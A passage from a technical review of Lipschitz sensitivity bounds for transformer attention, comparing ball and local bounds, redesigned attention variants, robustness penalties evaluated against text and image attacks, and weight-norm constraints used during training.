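The proof in the paper's appendix gives $n+1$ where the theorem has $4n+1$, which nearly halves the bound for long sequences when $\|A\|R^2$ is large. For the three tokens above, with $R=10$, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 625 using the theorem as stated and about 346 using the version in the proof, while the slope at the zero token is 67. For a layer with several heads, the bound is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

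The $R^4$ under the root is the square of the long-token effect shown in the one-dimensional proof. The growth with $\sqrt n$ arises because many outputs can depend on the same token. Suppose all $n$ tokens attend only to the same token and $W_V$ is the identity. If that token moves by $\delta$, all $n$ outputs move by $\delta$, and the output matrix as a whole moves by $\sqrt n\,\delta$.

Castin and colleagues proved that such inputs exist within the ball. Let $\gamma$ be the larger of two numbers: an eighth of the largest real eigenvalue of $A$, and the negative of the smallest one. With $W_V$ equal to the identity,

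$$\mathrm{Lip}\ge\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}}.$$

This worst case is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as $n\le1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$. Measured values of $R^2\gamma$ in pretrained GPT-2 and BERT are on the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, the exponential is $e^{200}$, which has 87 digits, so every real text satisfies the condition. At 10,000 tokens, the worst case is at least about 50.

The proof uses inputs with one token at the edge of the ball and all the others at a second point, arranged so that every token attends to the lone token. For other inputs of the same length, the local Lipschitz constant can be small. For example, it is 1 at any length if all tokens are identical.

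### Very long sequences

The ball bound goes to infinity with $n$, so for extremely long sequences it stops being useful. Another bound, which Castin and colleagues take from calculations by Geshkovski and others, does not depend on $n$ at all:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\|W_V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The proof treats the sequence as a probability distribution over token vectors, so only the share of tokens at each point in the vector space matters, not their number. But the resulting bound grows exponentially in $R^2$. The table compares this bound, for $\|W_V\|=1$, with the theorem's ball bound.

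| $\|A\|R^2$ | Bound independent of $n$ | Length at which it becomes the smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 59 tokens |
| 5 | 350,000 | about 400 million tokens |
| 10 | 15 billion | about $2\times10^{17}$ tokens |

Since $\|A\|$ is at least as large as $\gamma$, the product $\|A\|R^2$ in BERT and GPT-2 is about 100 or more. The bound then exceeds $10^{86}$, and no text is long enough for it to matter. Castin and colleagues found inputs of about $e^{2\gamma R^2}$ tokens whose local constant is of the order of $R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$, so the exponential is not just a weakness of the proof. These inputs have one token on one side and all the rest on the other.

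Growth with $R$ also depends on unusual arrangements of tokens. Castin and colleagues showed that when a fixed arrangement of $n$ tokens is scaled up, the local constant eventually levels off at no more than $\|W_V\|\sqrt n$, unless some token has a tie for its highest score. It levels off because each token ends up putting all its weight on one key, where softmax is flat. Arrangements with ties have probability zero if the tokens are random. Kim and colleagues' proof uses such an arrangement, with a token at exactly zero whose scores all remain tied at every scale. This limit describes real models only roughly, because their heads usually spread their weight over several keys.

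Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The same kinds of bound hold for masked attention. The ball bound still grows with $\sqrt n$ because every later token can put all its weight on the first one, even though masking removes about half the connections between tokens.

### Measured growth on real text

Castin and colleagues then measured local constants in trained models. They used BERT base, as an encoder with ordinary attention and as a decoder with masked attention, and GPT-2, with pretrained and with random weights. Both models represent each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The texts were *Alice in Wonderland* and AG_NEWS, a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they cut out ten non-overlapping passages, ran the model and recorded the inputs to a chosen attention layer.

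The local constant at an input is the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian there. With 100 tokens, the Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix with nearly six billion entries, so the norm was estimated by power iteration, without writing the matrix out.

The local constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ for the two BERT models on *Alice in Wonderland* and for the random GPT-2 on news. At that rate, doubling the length of a text raises the layer's sensitivity by about 19%, compared with 41% at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt n$. Going from 2 to 100 tokens raises it by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 7 at the worst-case rate.

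They also fed adversarial inputs directly to the attention layers, following the pattern in the proof, with one token set apart from the rest. The growth rate was then $\sqrt n$. For BERT, these token vectors had about the same norm as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, they needed a norm of 100, compared with about 28 for real text, and smaller norms produced slower growth.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ on ordinary text. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed, because the typical norm of the token vectors entering GPT-2's attention changes with the length of the text. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the model's learned position vectors, and therefore describe $n^{1/4}$ as a minimum rate on real data. The passages had at most 100 tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the rate holds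 over the much longer contexts of current language models.

### A bound from the attention weights

The ball bound is the same for every input in the ball. Yudin and colleagues instead bound the Jacobian at one particular input $X$, using the attention weights that the head computes there:

$$\|J(X)\|\le\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|M_i\|\Big).$$

$P$ is the $n$ by $n$ matrix of attention weights, $M_i$ is the softmax Jacobian for the weights of token $i$, and all norms are spectral norms. The term $\|P\|$ accounts for changes in the values while the weights stay fixed. The other term accounts for changes in the weights, with a factor of 2 because tokens affect the scores both as queries and as keys.

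Three simple patterns of attention show how the weights determine the bound. The last column assumes $\|W_V\|=1$.

| Every token attends to | $\|M_i\|$ | $\|P\|$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| all $n$ tokens equally | $1/n$ | 1 | $1+2\|X\|^2\|A\|/n$ |
| one token | 0 | between 1 and $\sqrt n$ | $\|P\|$ |
| two tokens equally | 1/2 | between 1 and $\sqrt{n/2}$ | $\|P\|+\|X\|^2\|A\|$ |

With uniform attention, the bound does not grow with sequence length, because $\|X\|^2$ is at most $nR^2$ and the $n$ cancels. With one-key attention, the bound depends on whether the tokens attend to different keys, not on their norms. $\|P\|$ is 1 if each token attends to a different key and $\sqrt n$, the worst case from the ball bound, if they all attend to the same one.

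When a token splits its attention between two keys, the squared norm of the input counts in full. The formula takes the maximum over tokens, so one such token is enough to raise the second term for the whole head.

Yudin and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention regardless of the text. Concentrated attention shrinks the second term, so it may be stabilizing. The first term limits that effect, because a change in the sink itself still changes the outputs of all the tokens that attend to it.

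For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the zero token attends uniformly and the other two attend almost entirely to themselves. The bound is about 134, twice the true norm of 67, while the two versions of the ball bound give 346 and 625. Yudin and colleagues also compared their bound with earlier ones in ViT-L, a large vision transformer, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and sequences of 196 image patches. Their bound was considerably tighter.

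That advantage may not hold for long texts. The squared norm $\|X\|^2$ can grow in proportion to $n$ once there are more tokens than coordinates per token. If some token still splits its attention between two keys, the local bound grows like $n$, faster than the ball bound, which grows like $\sqrt n$.

Yudin and colleagues also derive a ball bound, $\|W_V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)$, which is tighter than the theorem of Castin and colleagues as stated. For long sequences, the version with $n+1$ from Castin and colleagues' proof is even smaller once $\|A\|R^2$ is above about one half.

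A bound computed at one input can also fail at nearby inputs. With $R=100$ and the first token at 0.1, the first token attends almost entirely to the token at 100, and the local bound is about 5. Moving the first token to 0 raises the slope to 6,667. A bound that covers all changes up to a given size requires bounding the attention weights over the whole neighbourhood, which the pointwise formula does not do.

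Low sensitivity also makes the queries and keys harder to train. Yudin and colleagues proved that the derivatives of the attention output with respect to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are at most proportional to the same $\max_i\|M_i\|$. So when every token attends to a single key, or attends uniformly over a long sequence, the queries and keys receive almost no training signal.

### What each result allows a designer to do

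| Result | What it assumes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| No global bound (Kim and colleagues) | tokens of any length | proof that unmodified attention cannot be part of a globally bounded network |
| Ball bound (Castin and colleagues) | a maximum token length $R$ and a known number of tokens | one number, valid for every such input |
| Local bound (Yudin and colleagues) | the attention weights at a given input | a tighter number for that input, without a stated radius |

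Only the ball bound can be enforced directly as a constraint. Dividing an attention layer's output by this bound gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on the ball. Castin and colleagues consider this promising for vision transformers, where the number of patches is fixed. For text, the divisor would have to change with the input length or be set for the longest allowed input, in which case short inputs would lose much of their signal. Dividing by the bound that is independent of $n$ would be even worse because that bound is astronomically large for real weights.

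The local bound is more useful as a diagnostic. It shows which heads are sensitive on which inputs, and whether the cause is a two-way split of attention, large inputs or large weights. It can also be used as a training penalty, which discourages sensitivity but does not guarantee low sensitivity on new inputs.

Loose bounds can still be useful in theory. Meyer and colleagues studied prompt tuning, which adapts a fixed model by placing a prompt in front of its input, and asked how many input-output pairs a prompt can make the model reproduce. If a transformer has Lipschitz constant $L$, two nearly identical prompts lead to nearly identical outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable results. For a prompt of $m_p$ tokens, pairs of length $m$, vectors of length at most $r$ and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the share of possible outputs that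 any prompt can reach shrinks exponentially once the number of pairs exceeds

$$\frac{m_p}{m}\cdot\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}.$$

The limit depends on $L$ only through a logarithm. With $r=30$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a bound on $L$ that is a thousand times too large raises the limit by just three pairs for every $m$ tokens of prompt. Meyer and colleagues also use the bound that does not depend on $n$ to prove that a limit exists however long the prompt is. That limit grows roughly like $(2Lr)^d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates per token, so for models like BERT it is far too large to be informative about practical prompts.

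## Attention redesigned or penalized to change less

The sensitivity of dot-product attention has no global bound because it grows with the length of the token vectors. A designer can replace the dot product, shrink it when the vectors are long, or arrange the layer so that its derivative with respect to the query never exceeds 1. Training penalties only discourage high sensitivity, without changing the attention formula.

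### Distances in place of dot products

Kim and colleagues proposed scoring each key by its negative squared distance from the query, a design they call L2 attention. For tokens of width $D$ and $H$ heads, the weights of each head are

$$p_{ij}\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_iW_Q-x_jW_K\|^2}{\sqrt{D/H}}\right).$$

In standard attention, a token at zero gives every key the same score, so very distant tokens get as much weight as nearby ones. When scores are based on squared distance instead, a key's weight shrinks exponentially as the key moves away from the query, which more than offsets the growth of its value vector.

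This works only if the query and key matrices are the same. Each token's own key is then at distance zero from its query, so no other key can score higher. If the matrices differ, two distant keys can score higher than the token's own. For example, suppose each token is a single number $x$ with query $2x$ and key $x$. A token at $t$ has its query at $2t$, which is $t$ away from its own key but only $t/2$ away from the keys of tokens at $1.5t$ and $2.5t$. For large $t$, those two tokens share nearly all the attention weight, and the gap between them grows with $t$, so the output's sensitivity is unbounded.

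With equal matrices, a short calculation shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the other $n-1$ keys all lie at squared distance $u$ from the query, after the division. The average squared distance under the attention weights is

$$\frac{(n-1)\,u\,e^{-u}}{1+(n-1)e^{-u}}.$$

The largest value of this average over all $u$ is the number $m$ that solves $m\,e^{m+1}=n-1$, which grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. Placing the keys at different distances cannot raise this maximum. The average replaces the variance that grew without limit in the proof for dot-product attention.

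If a change is measured by its largest absolute coordinate, the layer's bound is $4m+1/\sqrt{D/H}$ times norms of the weight matrices. In the Euclidean norm, the bound grows like $\sqrt n\,(4m+1)$, because many outputs can still depend on the same token. The table gives both bounds for one head of width 1 whose weights all have norm 1.

| Tokens | $m$ | Bound, largest coordinate | Bound, Euclidean |
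|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 18.7 | 591 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 2,644 |

To check the logarithmic growth, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs that maximize the Jacobian norm. They used one head of width 1 with 100 to 1,000 tokens, and ran each search from 50 random starts. The largest norm they found grew with $\log n$ at nearly the same rate as the bound, but a gap remained, so the bound's constant factor may be loose.

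The theorem also requires multiplying each head's average of the tokens by $W_QW_Q^\top/\sqrt{D/H}$. Without this matrix, two tokens could be far apart in a direction that $W_Q$ maps to zero. Their distance in that direction would not affect the attention scores, but a small shift of attention weight from one token to the other could change the output by an arbitrarily large amount. Kim and colleagues expect the extra matrix to do little harm because a freely learned value matrix follows it.

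### The language test of L2 attention

Kim and colleagues measured how each change affects test loss by training small transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. They changed standard attention into the bounded version one step at a time and tuned each model on a validation set. Replacing dot products with distances hardly changed the test loss. Using one matrix for queries and keys raised it slightly, and restoring the lost parameters elsewhere did not help. The last step divided each attention layer by its bound in the largest-coordinate norm, which makes the layer a contraction. This raised the loss noticeably more at equal depth, but adding layers removed most of this increase.

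They also trained the models with a fixed learning rate, without the usual warm-up and decay. The table shows the best test loss in each run, measured as negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Layers | Dot-product | L2, same query and key matrix | L2 divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
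| 12 | did not train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | did not train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

The standard model failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained stably up to 18, the most that fitted on one GPU. The contractive version needed about twice the depth to come close to the standard model's best result. The experiment used small models from 2021 and a small dataset, so it is weak evidence of how much the constraint would hurt performance at the scale of current language models.

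Dividing attention by the bound also makes it usable in invertible residual networks. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues tried to recover $x$ from $x+cf(x)$, where $f$ was a randomly initialized attention layer with eight heads, and $x$ contained 64 tokens, one of them zero. They succeeded with L2 attention when $c$ was small enough, but failed with dot-product attention.

### Rescaling the scores to fit the input

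A designer can also keep the dot product and divide it by a number that grows with the vectors' norms. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) rescaled scores in a similar way for attention on graphs, where each node attends to its neighbours. In *ART*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) list this method among the defences that impose a Lipschitz constraint on a transformer.

How large the divisor must be depends on how attention multiplies its inputs. Let $q$, $k$ and $v$ be the greatest lengths among the query, key and value vectors, and let $c$ be the divisor. If a query moves by $\delta$, its scores change by up to $k\delta/c$ and its output by up to $kv\delta/c$. If the keys each move by up to $\delta$, the output changes by up to $qv\delta/c$. Both output changes are at most $\delta$ if $c$ is the largest of $qk$, $qv$ and $kv$. The divisor also changes with the input, but including $qk$ keeps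 the effect of that change bounded.

This choice keeps every score between −1 and 1, so attention is as unselective as it is with unit-length queries and keys at temperature 1. Multiplying the rescaled scores by a constant restores selectivity, but the part of the bound that comes from changes in the attention weights grows by the same factor.

### Cosine similarity and the constant in the denominator

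LipsFormer is a vision transformer designed for stable training. For its attention layers, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, rescale queries, keys and values to nearly unit length before using them:

$$q_i=\frac{x_iW_Q}{\sqrt{\|x_iW_Q\|^2+\epsilon}},$$

with the same formula for keys and values. The output is $\nu\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tau QK^\top)V$, where $\tau$ is an inverse temperature and $\nu$ sets the overall scale. The scores are $\tau$ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, or slightly less because of $\epsilon$.

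Each token's output has length at most $\nu$, but that alone does not give a Lipschitz bound. Without $\epsilon$, a one-dimensional query would be $y/|y|$, which jumps from −1 to 1 as $y$ passes zero. With $\epsilon$ in the denominator, the slope at zero is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, which is 1,000 for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. The Euclidean bound that Qi and colleagues prove therefore contains the same factor:

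$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(\tau(n-1)\big(n\|W_K\|+\|W_Q\|\big)+n\|W_V\|\Big).$$

For 128 tokens, $\tau=12$, $\nu=1$, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and weight matrices of norm 1, this bound is about 390 million. Two outputs of the layer can never be more than about 23 apart, so the bound is informative only when the input moves by less than about $6\times10^{-8}$. Much of the excess comes from the proof, which gives a bound that grows like $n^2$. Because the normalized vectors all lie in a ball, the bound of Castin and colleagues for inputs in a ball also applies. Combining it with the normalization's slope of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ gives about 2.4 million for the same numbers. Most of the remaining excess comes from the small $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, but it leaves vectors shorter than $\sqrt\epsilon$ well below unit length after normalization.

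Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, noticed that the official LipsFormer code sets $\epsilon$ to 0, which removes the guarantee. They used $10^{-6}$ in their own version and computed a bound of about $10^{130}$ for a whole trained network. They set $n$ to 128, the width of a head, but $n$ in the theorem is the number of tokens, so the bound would be even larger for texts longer than 128 tokens.

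These settings reduce selectivity only slightly. At $\tau=12$, two scores can differ by up to 24, and one key among a million needs a gap of only 16 to receive 90% of the weight. But a long value vector and a short one contribute almost equally, so a head can no longer use length to convey how strongly a feature is present.

### Division by d

Attention usually divides the dot product of a query and a key by $\sqrt d$, which suits vectors that point in unrelated directions. If their entries are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$ and a typical size of $\sqrt d$. But training can align a query with a key, and their dot product can then reach $d$. Tim Large and colleagues therefore proposed dividing by $d$ in 2024, and Newhouse and colleagues adopted the change.

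The analysis uses the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the Euclidean length of a vector divided by $\sqrt d$. A vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has RMS norm 1. The size of a whole sequence is the largest RMS norm of any token. Newhouse and colleagues proved that for small changes to the queries, keys and values, the change in the attention output $F$ satisfies

$$\|\Delta F\|\le\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)\,\big(\|\Delta q\|+\|\Delta k\|+\|\Delta v\|\big).$$

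The proof treats changes in the values and in the attention weights separately. If only the values change, the change in each output is a weighted average of the value changes, so it is no larger than the largest of them. If the queries or keys change, each score changes by at most $\|\Delta q\|\|k\|+\|q\|\|\Delta k\|$. The absolute changes in a token's weights add up to no more than the largest change in its scores, and multiplying by the size of the values gives the rest of the bound.

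The number of tokens does not appear, because this norm measures only the largest change in any single token. Converting the result to the Euclidean norm brings back the factor $\sqrt n$.

With all norms equal to 1, the bound is 1. Computing the queries, keys and values from the same input adds their three changes together, so Newhouse and colleagues multiply the layer's output by 1/3. They also give a formula for a score multiplier $s$ other than $1/d$, in which the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{sd}$. That factor is too small. The argument above gives

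$$\max\big(1,\ sd\,\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big).$$

The difference appears in an example with unit-norm vectors, $d=64$ and the usual $s=1/8$. Two keys point in opposite directions, as do their values, and the query is at right angles to both keys. Moving the query slightly towards one key moves the output 8 times as far, but the formula with $\sqrt{sd}$ gives a bound of only about 2.8 times.

At unit norm the scores again lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range to select one key among many. If queries and keys have norm $r$ and the values have norm 1, the scores range over $\pm r^2$ and the bound is $r$. For one key among 1,000 to receive 90% of the weight, $r$ must be at least about 2.1. Longer queries usually come from larger weight matrices, which also amplify changes in the layer's input, so the sensitivity to that input grows like $r^2$. Newhouse and colleagues could not reach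 high performance at unit norm, so they let the norms grow. The guarantee then depends on bounding the length of the vectors that reach each layer.

### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, include the residual connection in the design. For a query $x$ and context tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, their layer computes

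$$x-\eta\sum_jp_jAy_j,\qquad p_j\propto e^{x\cdot Ay_j},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The same matrix $A$ produces the scores and the values, and the layer subtracts the average instead of adding it. The sum is then the gradient of the convex function $\log\sum_je^{x\cdot Ay_j}$, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function.

The Jacobian with respect to the query is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. If none of these vectors is longer than $B$, the eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and $B^2$, and those of the Jacobian lie between $1-\eta B^2$ and 1. They stay within −1 and 1 if

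$$0\le\eta\le\frac2{B^2}.$$

Under this condition the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query, residual connection included, however many tokens the context contains.

The guarantee assumes that the context stays fixed. In self-attention, each token is both a query and part of the context, so changing the input usually changes both. For example, with one-dimensional tokens between −1 and 1 and $A=-1$, the condition allows $\eta=2$. If all the tokens have the same value $x$, the layer outputs $x+2x=3x$ for each of them. Changing this shared value therefore changes each output by three times as much, even though the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query.

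Furuya and colleagues prove that a finite Lipschitz constant also exists for changes to the context, measured by the average distance the tokens have to move. Apart from smaller factors, the constant in their proof grows like $e^{4\|A\|R^2}$ for tokens of norm at most $R$. At $\|A\|R^2=10$ the exponential alone exceeds $10^{17}$, so the result proves stability in principle but is not a practical certificate.

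The step-size condition is also difficult to apply because it requires knowing the largest possible length of $Ay$ at every layer, which Furuya and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to estimate or certify. An overestimate is safe but weakens the layer, since attention can move a token by at most $\eta B\le2/B$. Furuya and colleagues trained no models. Their main result is that such layers can approximate any scalar function with the same kind of Lipschitz limits. They also point to an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which starts from a similar gradient flow but defines the layer implicitly through an optimization problem.

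These designs behave differently on the tokens 0, $R$ and $-R$ from the unboundedness proof. The table gives the size of the slope at the zero token when all weights equal 1.

| Attention | $R=10$ | $R=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 67 | 6,667 |
| L2, same query and key matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Scores divided by the largest product of lengths | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity, $\tau=12$, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | 8,333 | 8,333 |
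| Gradient step, largest allowed $\eta$ | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Cosine attention has a global bound here, but at this input it is more sensitive than the original attention, which has no such bound. A token at exactly zero is its worst case, because normalization stretches a tiny query to nearly full length. Division by $d$ has no separate row because $d$ is 1 for these tokens, so dividing by it changes nothing.

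### Penalties without a guarantee

A penalty adds a measure of sensitivity to the training loss. JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), which Yudin and colleagues built from their local bound, penalizes the norm of the softmax Jacobian, summed over heads and layers. They report that it lowers the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian and improves results under attack on the image datasets CIFAR and Imagenette.

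Training can reduce this penalty by spreading attention evenly or by concentrating it on one key. Concentration is riskier because a flat region of softmax can lie next to a steep one, as in the earlier example with tokens at 0.1, 100 and −100. A penalty evaluated in the flat region would be close to zero.

Concentrated attention can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change. If attention is saturated, little gradient passes through the scores, so the attack may stall even when a harmful input lies nearby. A convincing test therefore needs adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and may, for example, search without gradients.

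ART, the Attention-Regularized Transformer of Bouri and colleagues, penalizes the whole attention layer. For each output coordinate and each input coordinate, it uses an upper limit on the size of the corresponding partial derivative over a set of inputs. With $\mathcal A_{ifjg}$ as the limit for output feature $f$ of token $i$ and input feature $g$ of token $j$, the training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{i,f,j,g}\mathcal A_{ifjg},$$

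where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum also runs over the attention layers. Unlike JaSMin's penalty, this one depends on the value and score matrices and on the size of the tokens, because all of them enter the derivatives.

The limits support a guarantee for a single layer. If an input changes by $\delta$, each output coordinate moves by at most the sum of $\mathcal A_{ifjg}|\delta_{jg}|$ over all input coordinates, provided the limits hold all the way from the old input to the new one. Bouri and colleagues also derive certified radii from the limits. But training reduces only their sum, so a few limits can still be large even when the sum is low.

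Their main text experiment used BERT-base on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Three standard attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, altered words in 1,000 randomly chosen test reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent. The third column shows the best result from the earlier defences in their comparison, which comes from a different defence in each row.

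| Attack | Plain BERT | Best earlier defence | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| TextFooler | 10.3 | 84.4 | 85.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 |
| TextBugger | 5.3 | 67.2 | 78.3 |

The improvement over plain BERT is very large, and clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. The improvement over the best earlier defence is 0.9 to 12.1 points, well below the gain of up to 36.9% that the abstract reports across IMDB and a second text task, QNLI. Training was more than ten times as fast as with adversarial methods, which generate attacks during training.

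Bouri and colleagues tested three small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. They reported that accuracy under attack rose by 5% to 25%, with 1.25 times the compute of standard training. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. One attack used a single gradient step and the other used two, which is a weak test because attacks with more steps often succeed where shorter ones fail.

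None of the attacks listed in the paper's evaluation settings was adaptive. The text results are somewhat more persuasive because TextFooler and BERT-Attack select substitutions using the model's output scores and do not need its gradients. However, these results still do not show how ART would fare against an attacker who targets its particular weaknesses.

### Query-key normalization, score capping and QK-Clip

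Developers of large language models also limit attention scores, but mainly to keep training stable. According to Newhouse and colleagues, exploding attention scores are a common cause of instability in large training runs. Three well-known remedies limit the scores, but none of them alone bounds the layer's output sensitivity.

Query-key normalization rescales each query and key to a fixed length, usually with a learned scale. This limits the scores, but the value vectors can still be arbitrarily long, so a small shift in the attention weights can move the output by any amount. Normalization also has a steep slope near zero, which LipsFormer limits with $\epsilon$. For tokens at 0, 100 and −100 with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and a scale of 1, the slope at the zero token is about 67,000, ten times that of plain dot-product attention. LipsFormer obtains a bound by also normalizing the values and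 keeping $\epsilon$ above zero.

Score capping replaces a score $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$, which always lies between $-c$ and $c$. Near zero, this function is almost exactly $s$, with a slope of 1. A token at zero has only zero scores, so the cap has no effect there, and the counterexample to a global bound applies unchanged to capped attention.

After a training step, QK-Clip shrinks a head's query and key weight matrices if the largest attention score in that step exceeded a threshold. It is part of MuonClip, the optimizer Moonshot AI used in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. QK-Clip checks only the inputs in the training batch, so a new input can still produce larger scores. It also doesn't limit the value vectors, and for any fixed matrices, larger token vectors make the slope steep again.

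Direct limits on all the weight matrices can replace these measures, at least in a small model. Newhouse and colleagues started from the recipe for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible. They removed its layer normalization, query-key normalization and tanh cap on logits, and divided the attention scores by $d$. Training diverged without limits on the weights. When they limited the norm of every weight matrix after each step, a model with 145 million parameters trained stably, but they leave open whether larger models would too.

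## Weights, activation functions, normalization and the bound for the whole network

A bound for the whole network requires a bound for every kind of layer, not only attention. The other layers also affect the attention bounds, because those bounds depend on the length of the token vectors, which weight matrices and normalization layers determine.

### Limiting the singular values of a weight matrix

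Training changes the weight matrices at every step, so a constraint on their largest singular values must be enforced at every step too. Any matrix factors as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate or reflect vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Computing this factorization is slow for large matrices, but some changes to $\Sigma$ do not require it. For example, $WW^\top W=U\Sigma^3V^\top$, so subtracting a multiple of this product from $W$ applies the same cubic polynomial to every singular value.

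Suppose a designer wants no singular value above 2, and a training step produces a matrix with singular values 2.10, 2.05, 1.00 and 0.20. The table shows what five methods do to this matrix.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result | Strict limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | multiplies all by the same number below 1 (here 0.95) | 1.995, 1.95, 0.95, 0.19 | only if the optimizer's steps have bounded norm |
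| Spectral normalization | rescales all so that the largest equals the limit | 2.00, 1.95, 0.95, 0.19 | yes, if the estimate of the largest is accurate |
| Orthogonal parameterization, times 2 | makes all equal | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | yes |
| Spectral hammer | resets only the largest | 2.00, 2.05, 1.00, 0.20 | no |
| Spectral soft cap | shrinks large values and barely changes small ones | 2.00, 1.96, 1.00, 0.20 | yes, with bounded steps |

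Weight decay is the oldest and most common of these methods, and developers normally use it for other reasons. It shrinks the matrix at every step, even when the norm is already far below the limit. Spectral normalization scales down all the singular values, although only the large ones break the limit. In the larger language models of Newhouse and colleagues, norms under spectral normalization exceeded their target by about 10%, because the method only approximated the largest singular value.

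An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain one. The first is a penalty on the difference between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. With suitable settings, one gradient step on this penalty turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $(3\sigma-\sigma^3)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69 and then 0.87. The values converge to 1, but there is time for only a few such steps after each training update, so the matrix is never exactly orthogonal and the limit on its Lipschitz constant is not strict.

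A parameterization instead trains an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and computes an orthogonal matrix from it, for example as the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$. For a 2 by 2 matrix, this exponential is a rotation, and $\theta$ only determines the angle. The limit holds for any value of $\theta$. Each training step must evaluate and differentiate the formula, but the finished model can store the resulting matrix and run at the usual speed. In the third approach, the optimizer moves along the surface formed by the orthogonal matrices, so the weight matrix stays orthogonal after every step.

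Orthogonality is a stronger requirement than a limit on the norm. A layer with an orthogonal square matrix cannot suppress irrelevant directions of its input, as an ordinary layer can by giving them singular values near zero. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the inventors of spectral normalization allowed smaller singular values because orthogonality loses information.

Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral hammer and the spectral soft cap. The hammer finds the largest singular value and sets it to the limit. In the example, the second-largest value also exceeds the limit, so the norm is still above it, at 2.05. The method suits optimizers whose steps change the matrix mainly in a few directions, as steps of the standard optimizer AdamW often do. It doesn't guarantee that the norm stays within the limit, because several singular values can grow in one step.

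The soft cap first replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$ and then applies $\sigma+\alpha\sigma^3$ to the result. For small $\sigma$ the two steps nearly cancel, and for large $\sigma$ the first removes more than the second restores. The strength $\alpha$ must be just large enough to bring a value of 2.10 back to 2, which is about 0.031 here. In general, $\alpha$ is a root of a fourth-degree polynomial that depends on the limit and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. As the learning rate falls towards the end of training, $\alpha$ falls too, so the cap does not keep shrinking weights that barely change. The related spectral hard cap approximates an exact cut-off at the limit, but its approximation error does not shrink with the learning rate and can build up late in training.

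### Muon and the limit 1/λ

Whether weight decay enforces a limit depends on the optimizer. At each step, weight decay multiplies the matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength, and the optimizer adds an update. If the update's spectral norm is at most $\eta$, the new norm satisfies

$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|\le(1-\lambda\eta)\|W\|+\eta.$$

The right-hand side equals $\|W\|$ when $\|W\|=1/\lambda$. Subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides gives

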